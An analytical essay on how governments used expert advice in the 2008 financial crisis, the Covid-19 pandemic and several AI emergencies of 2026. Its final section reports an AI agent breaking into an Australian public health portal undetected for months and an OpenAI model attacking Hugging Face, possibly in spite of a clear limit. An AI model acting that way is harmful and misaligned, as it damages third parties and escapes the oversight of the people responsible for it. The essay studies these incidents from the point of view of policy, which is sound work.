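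Paulson had run the investment bank Goldman Sachs until 2006 and brought several of its people to the Treasury. One of them, Neel Kashkari, later ran the rescue programme. Someone from a trading firm would naturally see the problem as a lack of buyers for mortgage securities. On that view, if the government bought the securities in bulk, they would have a price again and investors could see which banks were sound.

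Many academic economists thought the real problem was that banks had too little capital, which absorbs losses before a bank fails. A hypothetical bank with assets of 1,000 and debts of 950 has capital of 50. If its assets include mortgage securities that it values at 100 but are really worth 70, its true capital is only 20. If the government buys the securities for 70, capital stays at 20, although investors can now be sure of that figure. If it pays 100, capital rises to 50, but taxpayers have overpaid by 30. If it instead buys 30 of new shares, capital also rises to 50, but the government spends 30 instead of 100 and owns part of the bank.

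Swagel's account suggests that Congress influenced the Treasury's choice more than Wall Street habits did. After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, Treasury staff wrote down four options: buy bad assets, insure them, put capital into financial firms, or greatly expand federally guaranteed refinancing of mortgages. They did not ask for any of these powers that spring because they thought Congress would agree only once Paulson and Bernanke could say that the crisis was imminent, by which time it might be too late. Having a plan ready saved time in September, but it could not get Congress to vote sooner.

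Swagel argues that the Treasury asked for asset purchases because Congress "would never have approved a proposal to inject capital". In his account, House Republicans would have refused to let the government buy a large part of the banking system, and Democrats would not have passed an unpopular bill without political cover from Republicans. The Treasury adopted capital injections a few weeks later but never formally proposed them to Congress, so his claim is hard to test. If he is right, the experts had already limited their request to what they thought Congress would pass before Congress deferred to them.

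Critics made a more serious charge, that Paulson's team favoured its former colleagues. Lehman, a competitor of Goldman, had failed, but AIG got a loan and paid its trading partners in full, including $12.9 billion to Goldman. Swagel calls it "too easy—and wrong" to think that Paulson was looking after Wall Street or a particular firm, but concedes that readers will find an insider's account defensive. Two other replies don't depend on trusting an insider. The AIG loan came from the Fed, and two foreign banks, Société Générale and Deutsche Bank, received nearly as much from AIG as Goldman did.

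Those replies address the charge that officials did favours for the industry, but officials can also be captured by coming to share its outlook. According to Swagel, Treasury officials regarded securitisation and the new derivatives as "fundamentally a good thing", though they worried about how these would behave under stress. A career on Wall Street would encourage that view, but many academic economists held it too.

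### What the Fed's economists had missed

Before the crisis, the Fed was better placed than any other American regulator to see the danger. It had around 500 professional economists and 2,500 supervisors with access to the banks, according to *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015). The paper examines transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, the governors and regional bank presidents who meet eight times a year to set interest rates.

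Golub and colleagues counted words in the committee's meetings from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times per meeting, while subprime mortgages and the instruments built on them hardly came up until 2007. According to VoxEU, the count for two of those instruments fell again in 2008, when the committee was busy containing the damage. Word counts measure attention but can't show what anyone understood, so Golub and colleagues also read particular meetings closely.

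In June 2005 the committee held its most intensive discussion of housing before the crisis. Joshua Gallin, a staff economist, compared prices with rents and warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 per cent. Other staff thought that ordinary economic causes could explain the prices, or that mortgage insurers had an unusually large cushion against losses. A colleague from San Francisco used simulations from the Fed's model of the economy to counter worries about a bubble.

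The committee's members were just as divided. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, said that his supervisory staff saw the property boom in parts of Florida as "an accident waiting to happen". Governor Susan Bies pointed out that adjustable-rate mortgages had risen from 16 to 50 per cent of new loans in a year, and asked where market discipline would come from if lenders sold the risk on. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed suggested that property might be too cheap.

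So people at the Fed had raised much of the relevant evidence three years before the panic. Golub and colleagues considered four reasons why it had so little effect: capture by the financial industry, the free-market ideology of Alan Greenspan (chairman until 2006), unrealistic economic models, and organisational routine. They found no evidence of capture, though favours are less likely than shared assumptions to show up in transcripts. Ideology and models each played some part, and routine seems to have been crucial because it weakened the effect of dissent and awkward events.

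The routines protected three assumptions: that monetary policy should target inflation and leave bubbles alone, that investment managers' self-interest generally keeps dangerous risks from building up, and that a central bank can control the damage after a bubble bursts. Golub and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Bernanke and Mark Gertler for this view. Bernanke's expertise may therefore help explain the Fed's record both before and during the crisis, because economists who trust their ability to limit the damage from a crash have less reason to watch for one and are readier to act when it comes.

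In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz put more weight on the economists' training. Their earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, applied topic modelling to the committee's transcripts from 2000 to 2008. This statistical method groups words that tend to appear together, so researchers can see which subjects fill a meeting and whether speakers connect them. Macroeconomics, which deals with totals such as growth, employment and inflation, dominated throughout. Housing, subprime lending and the securities made from the loans remained separate topics, and the members never connected them to explain how mortgage defaults could bring down firms that held the securities. The sociologists' close reading of the transcripts supported the same conclusion.

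The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee seems to have had little sense of a meltdown even after Lehman failed. It met the following day and left its interest rate unchanged. In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, the economist Brad DeLong found many members congratulating themselves on having had the strength not to rescue Lehman. Yet the Fed made its loan to AIG that same day, and two evenings later Bernanke was in Pelosi's office asking for emergency legislation. Congress apparently followed the expert judgement of a few people around the chairman, who had changed their minds faster than many of their colleagues.

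More economists of the same kind would probably not have helped before the crisis, because the Fed already had hundreds. But once the panic started, Congress had no good substitute for the people who had failed to see it coming. The Fed could lend within hours, the Treasury had a list of options, and both were in constant touch with the markets. Members also could not easily have checked the Fed's record, because it publishes its meeting transcripts after five years and its June 2005 discussion was still secret when they voted.

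### The Office of Financial Research

After the crisis, Congress tried to build the missing knowledge. The Dodd-Frank Act created a council of top regulators, chaired by the treasury secretary, to watch for risks to the whole financial system. It also created the Office of Financial Research, inside the Treasury, to supply the council with data and analysis (Kutler 2026, *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*). According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*, the office has one centre each for data, research and computing. Fees on large financial firms pay for it.

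A new office was better suited to supplying missing data than to making regulators pay attention. Regulators in 2005 did not act on much of what they already knew, and they could have ignored the new office's reports too. But its staff might have thought more independently, because people who do not set interest rates have less reason to interpret everything in terms of inflation and growth.

Republicans have tried several times to abolish the office. Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills to do so in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In June 2025 the Republican majority on the Senate Banking Committee called the office "duplicative" and confirmed that it planned to eliminate the office through a budget provision. The provision, described in Notes on the Crises (2025), did not name the office but would have moved its fee income into the government's general fund, leaving it with no money to spend. The law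 President Trump signed that July did not abolish the office, according to Feldberg's *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*.

The Treasury then shrank the Office of Financial Research. Its staff halved in 2025, and in 2026 employees learned of a further 30 per cent cut, according to CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026). The office puts its staff at the equivalent of 189 full-time employees in the 2025 fiscal year and 72 in 2026. It expects its spending to fall from $100.5 million in 2025 to $62 million in 2027, and its research centre to lose over 40 per cent of its budget.

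Feldberg argues that this is a bad time to cut the office because financial innovation is speeding up again. The Fed's failure before 2008 is a reason to pay for a second group that might look at the same banks differently, although the charge of duplication has some force, given how many economists the Fed employs. Cutting the office would not reduce the federal deficit, because the industry's fees fund it (Government Executive, 2026).

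## What did the Covid-19 pandemic show about relying on scientific advisers?

In January 2020 British ministers had a panel of scientists they could call together within days, whereas Congress had no such panel of independent economists when the financial crisis reached it in 2008. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) consists of government scientists and outside researchers, mostly from universities, whom the government's chief scientific adviser assembles afresh for each emergency. Ministers largely followed its advice until the first lockdown in March, but Britain still had one of the worst early death tolls in the developed world.

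### How SAGE worked in early 2020

Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, called the first meeting on 22 January and chaired the committee with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. They and SAGE's secretariat chose the first members, looking for people who had modelled epidemics or worked on emergencies such as Ebola. Hallett (2025), the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, counts 105 meetings over two years, with contributions from more than 350 scientists. Government departments sent observers, who reported back but took no part in the debate.

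Vallance admitted to the inquiry that there was a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known". So officials' existing contacts affected which outsiders they listened to, much as they affect which colleagues officials listen to. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought that researchers from two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that this made its advice less robust.

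Modelling results passed through two groups before they reached ministers. University teams took their results to a sub-group called SPI-M-O, where they compared and criticised one another's work. SPI-M-O reported to SAGE, whose secretariat wrote up each meeting as a single consensus view. Vallance and Whitty then briefed ministers, usually at COBR, the government's emergency committee. One of SPI-M-O's chairs said that reaching a consensus added two days at most. But most of the scientists never spoke to a minister, and Vallance and Whitty were careful not to repeat what ministers had said. The chair of the behavioural science group told the inquiry that its advice often seemed to vanish "into a black hole".

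Ministers often asked questions that scientists could not answer, because the questions were too vague or called for more detail than any model could supply. A bigger problem was that ministers did not make clear what they wanted to achieve or which measures they would rule out. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, said the group was slow to study lockdown in detail because nobody knew whether such a radical step was politically acceptable. The experts narrowed the options before the politicians saw them, as the US Treasury apparently did in 2008.

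Many ministers also misread the models. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as the number of cases next week, while a scenario estimates what would happen under stated conditions. In late February, SAGE considered a "reasonable worst case" scenario in which nobody acted to slow the epidemic, 80 per cent of the population caught the virus and 1 per cent of those infected died. In a country of about 67 million people, that means roughly 54 million infections and 540,000 deaths. Hallett found that politicians often took such figures for predictions. In autumn 2020 the government publicly justified a second lockdown with draft worst-case scenarios, and newspapers and some politicians then attacked the modellers when events turned out less badly.

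### Advice that nobody wanted to question

Lawrence Freedman is a historian of war who served on the official inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid-19*, Freedman (2020) used the minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, to trace how Britain came to delay strict measures. On 25 February SAGE noted evidence from Wuhan, Hong Kong and Singapore that closing schools, isolating households and keeping people apart could cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, to about one. The next day, modellers wrote that the government could either start with strict measures and relax them or start with mild ones and add more. They called the choice a "political decision".

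SAGE recommended the gradual approach, although its minutes recorded that earlier and combined measures would have more effect. One reason was that adding measures one at a time would let researchers see what each one did, but the main argument was that people might not obey strict rules for long. On 13 March the committee received a study from Imperial College indicating that the epidemic was further advanced than members had thought and would overwhelm intensive care. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

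If an epidemic is growing exponentially and infections double every three and a half days, waiting a week to act leaves four times as many. Vallance later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave, the BBC reported.

Freedman thinks ministers should have questioned this advice early, but didn't because it suited them by giving them more time before they had to damage the economy. Politicians at least have a motive to question experts who bring bad news. Freedman compares the ministers' failure to question the advice with the handling of intelligence on Iraq's weapons. In 2002 ministers assumed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and asked how it might use them in a war, without asking how solid the evidence was.

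A minister can ask why scientists expect people to disobey without understanding epidemiology. Politicians may even know more than virologists about how the public will behave, and by the second week of March the public mood was visibly changing. Questions might also have revealed SAGE's assumption that the responsible authorities were protecting care homes. Hospitals were discharging elderly patients, some of them carrying the virus, into those homes, and it seems that nobody asked SAGE what effect this would have.

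Questioning scientific advice can also lead a government to a worse decision. On 20 September 2020 Boris Johnson, the prime minister, held a meeting to hear from scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice. The government then chose weak restrictions despite warnings. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, a short lockdown around that time might have shortened or even prevented the one that began in November. By September the dissenters' advice was more convenient than the mainstream advice, so Freedman's argument implies that Johnson should have questioned the dissenters hardest.

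### The Inquiry's conclusions

Hallett published the Inquiry's findings on political decisions in November 2025. She judged the response of all four British governments "too little, too late", but thought SAGE had given high-quality advice under severe pressure. She also defended its consensus method. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, had argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, replied that a single view gives ministers too few options. As a compromise, Hallett would keep the consensus but have SAGE state how confident it is and where it is unsure.

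Hallett is less critical than Freedman of the distance between scientists and ministers, because it protected the advice from political pressure. She mainly recommends procedural changes. The government should keep a register of willing experts and update it through open applications. It should also pay experts for time away from their jobs and publish technical advice as early as possible. Most SAGE members worked unpaid on top of their university jobs. Some received threats, and Whitty needed police protection for nine months. Hallett doubts that scientists will volunteer so readily next time. The UK government has said it broadly agrees with her recommendations.

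Having too few advisers also caused delays. Northern Ireland's health department had a part-time chief scientific adviser, who had no deputy and was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020. The group that interpreted SAGE's work for local conditions did not exist until late April. England's public health agency had a budget of £287 million for 2019/20. The government later allocated £37 billion to the test-and-trace service, which it had to set up in a hurry. A bigger agency would have given the service something to build on, though some of that spending would still have been necessary.

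The Inquiry itself was careless in reporting a model's result. Its report stated that modelling "has established" that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the certainty of that wording in a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. Connah replied for the Inquiry, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the regulator was not disputing the Inquiry's conclusions about the timing of lockdowns. That is fair, but Hallett had criticised ministers for much the same mistake, and her staff had years to get the wording right.

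### What "following the science" left out

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase gave them political cover, and it was roughly true that they were taking SAGE's advice. But the phrase implied that science had settled questions that it could not.

Suppose modellers knew that closing schools for a month would prevent 2,000 deaths, mostly among old people, and education researchers knew exactly how far eight million children would fall behind. A minister would still have to decide how much lost schooling is worth a life saved, and epidemiologists have no special authority on that. Even SAGE's main goal in early 2020, to keep the health service from being overwhelmed, was partly a choice about what mattered most. Hallett concluded that the phrase "following the science" blurred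 the line between advice and policy, and so obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. She thinks it may also have contributed to the abuse of scientists.

Ministers were also short of economic advice. SAGE did not cover economics, and the government set up no economic equivalent. Officials discussed one in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the necessary experts. Yet the Treasury never produced an overall estimate of the cost of a lockdown or the cost of letting infections rise. Its chief economic adviser said there were too many unknowns. In a September briefing, the Treasury urged the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown, which it called "catastrophic" for the economy, but it did not analyse the alternative. A month later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

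Hallett judged that the Treasury's confidence in its own staff was misplaced. In this case, having in-house experts gave the government a reason not to consult outside experts.

### Sweden, the United States and Switzerland

Sweden's government came closer to delegating decisions to experts than to deferring to their advice. The constitution stops ministers from running government agencies directly, and for most of 2020 the Public Health Agency and its chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, led the response. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary advice, with no general lockdown, and kept primary schools open. Parliament later passed binding limits on gatherings and restaurants, and a temporary Covid law in January 2021 gave the government more powers.

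In the first months of the pandemic, Sweden had many more deaths than its Nordic neighbours, but by most estimates its excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe. An official Swedish commission concluded in 2022 that the voluntary approach was broadly right but that the country should have acted more forcefully early on. It also criticised the government for relying so heavily on one agency, where a single director-general was ultimately responsible for the assessments. Relying on the agency gave Sweden a clear and consistent policy, but it left ministers with little independent advice for judging whether the agency was wrong.

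The United States had many eminent experts in government. President Trump set up a White House task force in January 2020, and its televised briefings made two of its doctors, Anthony Fauci and Deborah Birx, household names. But Trump often contradicted them. In April he speculated at a briefing about treating patients with injections of disinfectant, and by October he was calling Fauci "a disaster". He had also brought in Scott Atlas, a radiologist and health-policy scholar from Stanford, who was much more sceptical of restrictions. A leader who dislikes the advice of in-house experts can generally find a qualified person who disagrees with it and add that person to the staff.

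America also had a technical failure that was separate from its politics. In early February the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national health agency, sent out test kits with a faulty component, and many state laboratories could not get them to work. Federal rules made it hard for university and commercial laboratories to use their own tests until the end of the month. For several weeks officials had little idea how far the virus had spread. The CDC was among the world's most respected health agencies, but relying on it as the only supplier of tests caused most of the damage.

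*Taskforces* (Mavrot, Schlaufer and colleagues, 2024) compares Switzerland's use of in-house and outside experts in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. It draws on official documents and interviews with 25 politicians, officials and scientists. In the financial crisis, the government relied on specialists from its finance department and the central bank. These specialists had been discussing the risks with decision-makers for two or three years, so the two groups trusted each other and could work quickly and in secret. But the specialists all thought alike, and parliament and the public later questioned the decision to rescue the bank UBS.

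During the pandemic, the government accepted a proposal from academics for a new scientific task force. Its members had up-to-date knowledge and were free to criticise ministers, which they did in public. But they were mostly epidemiologists and took a long time to learn to work with the health office. The government made only partial use of the two permanent commissions it already had, on pandemics and vaccination.

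Mavrot and colleagues conclude that permanent in-house experts suit crises that recur in a familiar form, such as bank failures, and that an improvised task force suits a real surprise. They class the pandemic as a slow-building crisis that governments had ignored and then treated as a surprise. The advice makes sense, but the study covers each arrangement in only one type of crisis, so its findings could reflect the type of crisis rather than the type of expert. People who took part in a bank rescue may also remember it as smoother than it was.

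### Did governments want advisers to blame?

Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bespoke scapegoats* that so many governments created temporary scientific boards, despite already having health agencies, because a temporary board is easier to blame. A permanent agency can limit what ministers do and answer back in public. Ministers can choose a temporary board's members, set its questions and dissolve it if it causes trouble. Because the board is small and official, the public can easily see whom to hold responsible.

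One study compared the United States, Britain, Italy, Poland, Uganda and Sweden, using government documents, news reports and published case studies. Its best example is Poland, where 13 of the 17 members of the Medical Council resigned in January 2022 because the government was ignoring their recommendations. A week later the prime minister replaced the council with a new one of 29 members, including experts on social and economic questions.

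Britain fits Koppl and colleagues' account less well. They count SAGE as a temporary board because its membership changes with each emergency, but the procedure is older than the pandemic, and Vallance and Whitty picked the first scientists. They also treat the officials who sat in on meetings as a means of control. Yet the minutes that Freedman examined showed only a minor role for Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, who attended four early meetings. To explain Sweden, which created no temporary board, Koppl and colleagues point to a fragile coalition that had promised two liberal parties to support business. That explanation seems weak, since other governments at least as friendly to business did lock down.

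The study is exploratory and uses its cases to form hypotheses, so it shows that blame-shifting could explain these boards, but not how often it does. A government facing a new virus also has a legitimate reason to appoint a board, because its agencies do not know enough. Even so, the Polish case is a warning about relying on experts whom a minister brings in during a crisis, because they can leave as quickly as they arrived. Koppl and colleagues want legislatures to vet the members of such boards.

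### How experts lost influence in Quebec

Quebec's public health advisers lost influence even though they had excellent access to the government. The magazine Policy Options describes them presenting their recommendations inside the premier's own crisis unit, whereas the Swiss task force was outside government.

Lemor, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Why did the influence of experts erode during the COVID-19 pandemic?*, used quantitative and qualitative methods to study how scientists' projections, the strictness of government policy and public support moved together in the province. Early in the pandemic, worst-case projections had a considerable effect on policy. As successive waves brought new alarming projections, people grew fatalistic, and support fell for both the restrictions and the projections. Montpetit, Lemor and colleagues, summarizing the work in *When crises become the new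 normal*, explain that the government increasingly followed public opinion.

They see two possible lessons. If people get used to a crisis, governments may ignore sound advice and make things worse. If experts exaggerate to get attention and their forecasts prove wrong, they damage their credibility, perhaps on other subjects too. The two problems call for different remedies, and a decline in experts' influence is consistent with both. The decline could also be partly healthy. By 2022 most adults had had a vaccine and governments knew far more about the harm restrictions caused, so a minister had good reasons to give epidemiologists less weight than in March 2020.

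*Beyond Evidence* (Lemor and Montpetit, 2024), an earlier study of press conferences in Quebec and Sweden, used software to classify how speakers described the pandemic. Its findings suggest that these descriptions also affected policy, often independently of the evidence.

### Outsiders with the power to act

For vaccines, Britain and the United States went further than asking outsiders for advice. They put people from the drug industry in charge.

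Britain's Vaccine Taskforce began in spring 2020 as a small team of civil servants. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that they had little expertise in the industry and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Vallance first added an advisory board of scientists, manufacturers and regulatory specialists, which met the team every two weeks. Then in May Johnson appointed Bingham to chair the taskforce and report directly to him. The taskforce had clearer instructions than SAGE ever did. Johnson and Bingham agreed on three objectives, another taskforce member told the inquiry, and the first was to get vaccines for people in Britain as soon as possible.

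Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, started the same month. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK, led the scientific side, and Gustave Perna, an army general, ran logistics. The government backed six vaccines that used three technologies and paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. If six vaccines each have an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. This approach wastes many doses, but that waste was small compared with the harm of a longer pandemic. Both countries began vaccinating in December 2020.

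It is hard to say how much the outsiders contributed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* praises the taskforce, but also credits Britain's research base, existing vaccine networks, a flexible regulator and the government's willingness to spend money before the results were in. In a closing submission to the Inquiry, lawyers for one participant contrasted the vaccine programme with the search for treatments, which they called slower and more bureaucratic. The comparison is useful because the same government ran both, though treatments may have been harder to find. Luck also played a part. Another submission to the Inquiry pointed out that vaccines lay outside the chief scientific adviser's job. Vallance got involved largely because of his background in medicine and industry, which his successors may not share.

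Appointing industry insiders also creates conflicts of interest. Slaoui kept his GSK shares while the programme funded a vaccine that GSK was developing with another company, and as a contractor he avoided some of the ethics rules for federal employees. In Britain, critics objected that Johnson had appointed Bingham without an open competition. But neither Slaoui nor Bingham decided whether a vaccine was safe and effective. Independent regulators decided that after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so a biased choice of supplier could have wasted money without leading to people being given a useless vaccine.

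### What could carry over to AI

Governments could use most of these procedures for AI with little change. A register of experts with agreed pay would be useful in any field, and for AI it could include people who already hold security clearances. Ministers could also tell their advisers early which options they would consider, because an evaluator who doubts that a government would ever order a company to withdraw a model has little reason to work out how a withdrawal would work.

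The research base would be much harder to reproduce for AI. Epidemiologists have worked in universities and public agencies for generations. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the virus's genome for anyone to study. Several British teams could therefore model the same epidemic independently and check one another's work. The company that develops a frontier model usually holds its weights, training records and usage logs, so a professor who understands such systems in general may still be unable to repeat a test on the model officials are worried about.

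Choosing members for an AI version of SAGE would therefore be difficult. Academics would be fairly independent but might know little about the model involved. The developer's staff would know it best but have a stake in the advice, and a rival's staff would have a different stake and less knowledge. A government could reduce the problem by giving the committee a legal right to the developer's data, or by having its own testers examine each model before any emergency. This makes permanent in-house staff more valuable for AI than they were for Covid, when British ministers could find much of the expertise they needed in universities.

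The approach used for vaccines would suit some AI tasks better than others. An experienced outsider could take charge of getting a security fix into every hospital, because officials can count the hospitals that have installed it. The approach would be less suited to deciding whether an AI model is safe to release, because AI has no equivalent of a large clinical trial. If an executive from the industry judged a model too leniently, the government might not find out until the model had done harm.

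## How well did governments judge the AI emergencies of 2026?

In several AI emergencies of 2026, a private company held most of the evidence that governments needed. Officials had to judge a new model skilled at hacking (April), an AI agent's breach of an Australian health portal (June), OpenAI's disclosure that a model had attacked another technology company (July), and a new line of attack on encryption (November). They did best on encryption, a field in which governments had employed specialists for decades, but it was also the only case in which anyone could read the evidence.

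### A warning to the banks

On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Anthropic was launching Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two officials wanted the banks to know about the danger and take precautions. Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) noted that every bank at the meeting was systemically important, meaning that its failure could harm the whole financial system. RTÉ reported that most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings, which made it easier to gather them quickly.

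The government acted in the same week as the launch, but apparently without testing the model first. Anthropic had announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks that Anthropic-class AI now poses a systemic cyber risk* argued that the official alarm rested on the company's own materials, though the site could not know what officials had heard in private. But PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that a week after the meeting, the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, was seeking access to the model so that staff could look for weaknesses.

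The Fed waited much longer for access to Mythos. In July CNBC reported, in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), that the Fed had lacked access for at least three months after the meeting, while other institutions had started fixing their systems. The Fed declined to comment, and CNBC could not tell whether the Fed had the model by then. In a speech on 1 May, which GARP quotes, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that the Fed knew Mythos made it faster to find vulnerabilities and would consider how to supervise banks' use of such tools "as we learn more".

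The lack of access makes supervision harder. Suppose a bank reports that it has run Mythos on its payment system and fixed the ten worst flaws. A supervisor who has not used the model has to take the bank's word, because they can't judge whether the bank searched properly or whether ten is a plausible number. Punchbowl News reported that when Representative Bill Foster asked bank regulators at a House hearing which banks had Mythos, or how many, they declined to give details, though they may have been protecting confidential information.

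Two things limited the government's access to the model. Anthropic had restricted it, at first to about 40 technology companies, according to Reuters, and then to some banks as well, because a wide release would also have made it available to attackers. The company was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its technology. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, had ended its contract with Anthropic on 9 March. On 8 April, the day after the bank meeting, an appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision. Meanwhile, another part of the government was relying on Anthropic's warning.

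In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology chiefs at federal agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use Mythos. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force four months later. An AI specialist on the Fed's staff might have asked for Mythos sooner, but could not have settled the Pentagon's dispute.

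Britain could form its own view because the UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government. In April, the institute found that Mythos was the first model to beat its small simulated company network. It also said that the network was weakly defended. The result is good evidence that the model could attack a careless organisation without help, but much weaker evidence that it could get into a large bank, which has staff watching for intruders.

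The institute was similarly careful in December, when it reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. It noted that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Even so, it thought the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as a "Critical" cyber risk. Tests like this let a government check a developer's claim instead of simply believing or ignoring it. But the institute does not supervise banks, so its finding still had to reach bank supervisors.

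The American decision was probably not a bad one, even though officials had skipped the testing. A meeting and an earlier round of security fixes cost little compared with a successful attack on a major bank, so an unverified warning was enough to justify them. It would not have been enough to justify ordering banks to take their payment systems offline, for example. Anthropic's claims about the model's power also served as advertising, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check them before the government does anything expensive.

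### Incidents that officials learned about from others

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November report by the trade publication Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

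The first step, noticing the intrusion, failed here, so Australian officials' ability to judge the evidence made no difference. Australia had announced plans for an AI safety institute in November 2025, but testing models does not reveal what an agent has done to a particular portal. The portal's own security staff were probably best placed to notice, and they could have spotted an intruder without knowing that it was an AI system.

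A delay of about three months is serious even if little harm follows. Many organisations delete their access logs after a few weeks or months, so investigators who start late may have less to work with. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients would have gone all that time without a warning. A hotline like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed would help companies that want to report quickly, but governments need a legal deadline for those that are slow or reluctant.

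American officials at least knew about the next incident, because OpenAI disclosed in July that its model had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. To check OpenAI's account, officials would want Hugging Face's server logs, which could show what the attacker did there, and OpenAI's record of the run, which could show what instructions the model received and how it reached an outside company.

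CAISSI's testing agreements do not obviously help with that, because a test can show that a model is capable of an attack but not what it did on a given day. If the model was following a badly written instruction, the remedy might be tighter rules for the people running it. If it ignored a clear limit, the developer has a harder problem, and officials would want to know whether other copies of the model might do the same.

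In October the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began over the summer. CBS News reported that the commission had sought documents on safety incidents. A subpoena lets officials obtain records that a company would rather keep to itself. But the process is slow, and the commission looks for unfair or deceptive practices, which is a different question from whether a model is dangerous. Its lawyers would also need someone who could read an AI agent's records and notice what was missing.

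### An attack on lattice cryptography

Encryption keeps data private by making an attacker solve a mathematical problem too hard to solve in practice. Most of the internet has long used methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, that a large quantum computer could break. NIST therefore published replacements in 2024. Two, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

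On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattice problems. One described a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of the problems behind both standards faster than any earlier method. The other three strengthened confidence in a slower type of lattice cryptography. Rumours that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption had been spreading for days.

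The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which is outside government, gave a reassuring answer the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks on the two standards, and those attacks are already far beyond practical reach. CIRG consists of 21 researchers from universities and companies, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. They serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

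An asymptotically faster attack can need more computation than an older one on small problems, because its advantage appears only as the problem grows. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^(n/10) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n^(log₂ n). When n is 256, the old attack takes about 2^26 steps and the new one takes 2^64. When n is 4,096, the old attack takes about 2^410 steps and the new one takes only 2^144.

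The real standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more components of that size, so they stay outside the range where the new method has an advantage. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the smallest version of either standard.

The group expected others to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would matter in practice. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older methods. It also wanted NIST to standardise more systems built on different mathematics, even if they were less efficient, and asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

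This answer was quick partly because Anthropic had arranged for early review. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Some of the reviewers therefore had two weeks before the public saw anything. They also used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost.

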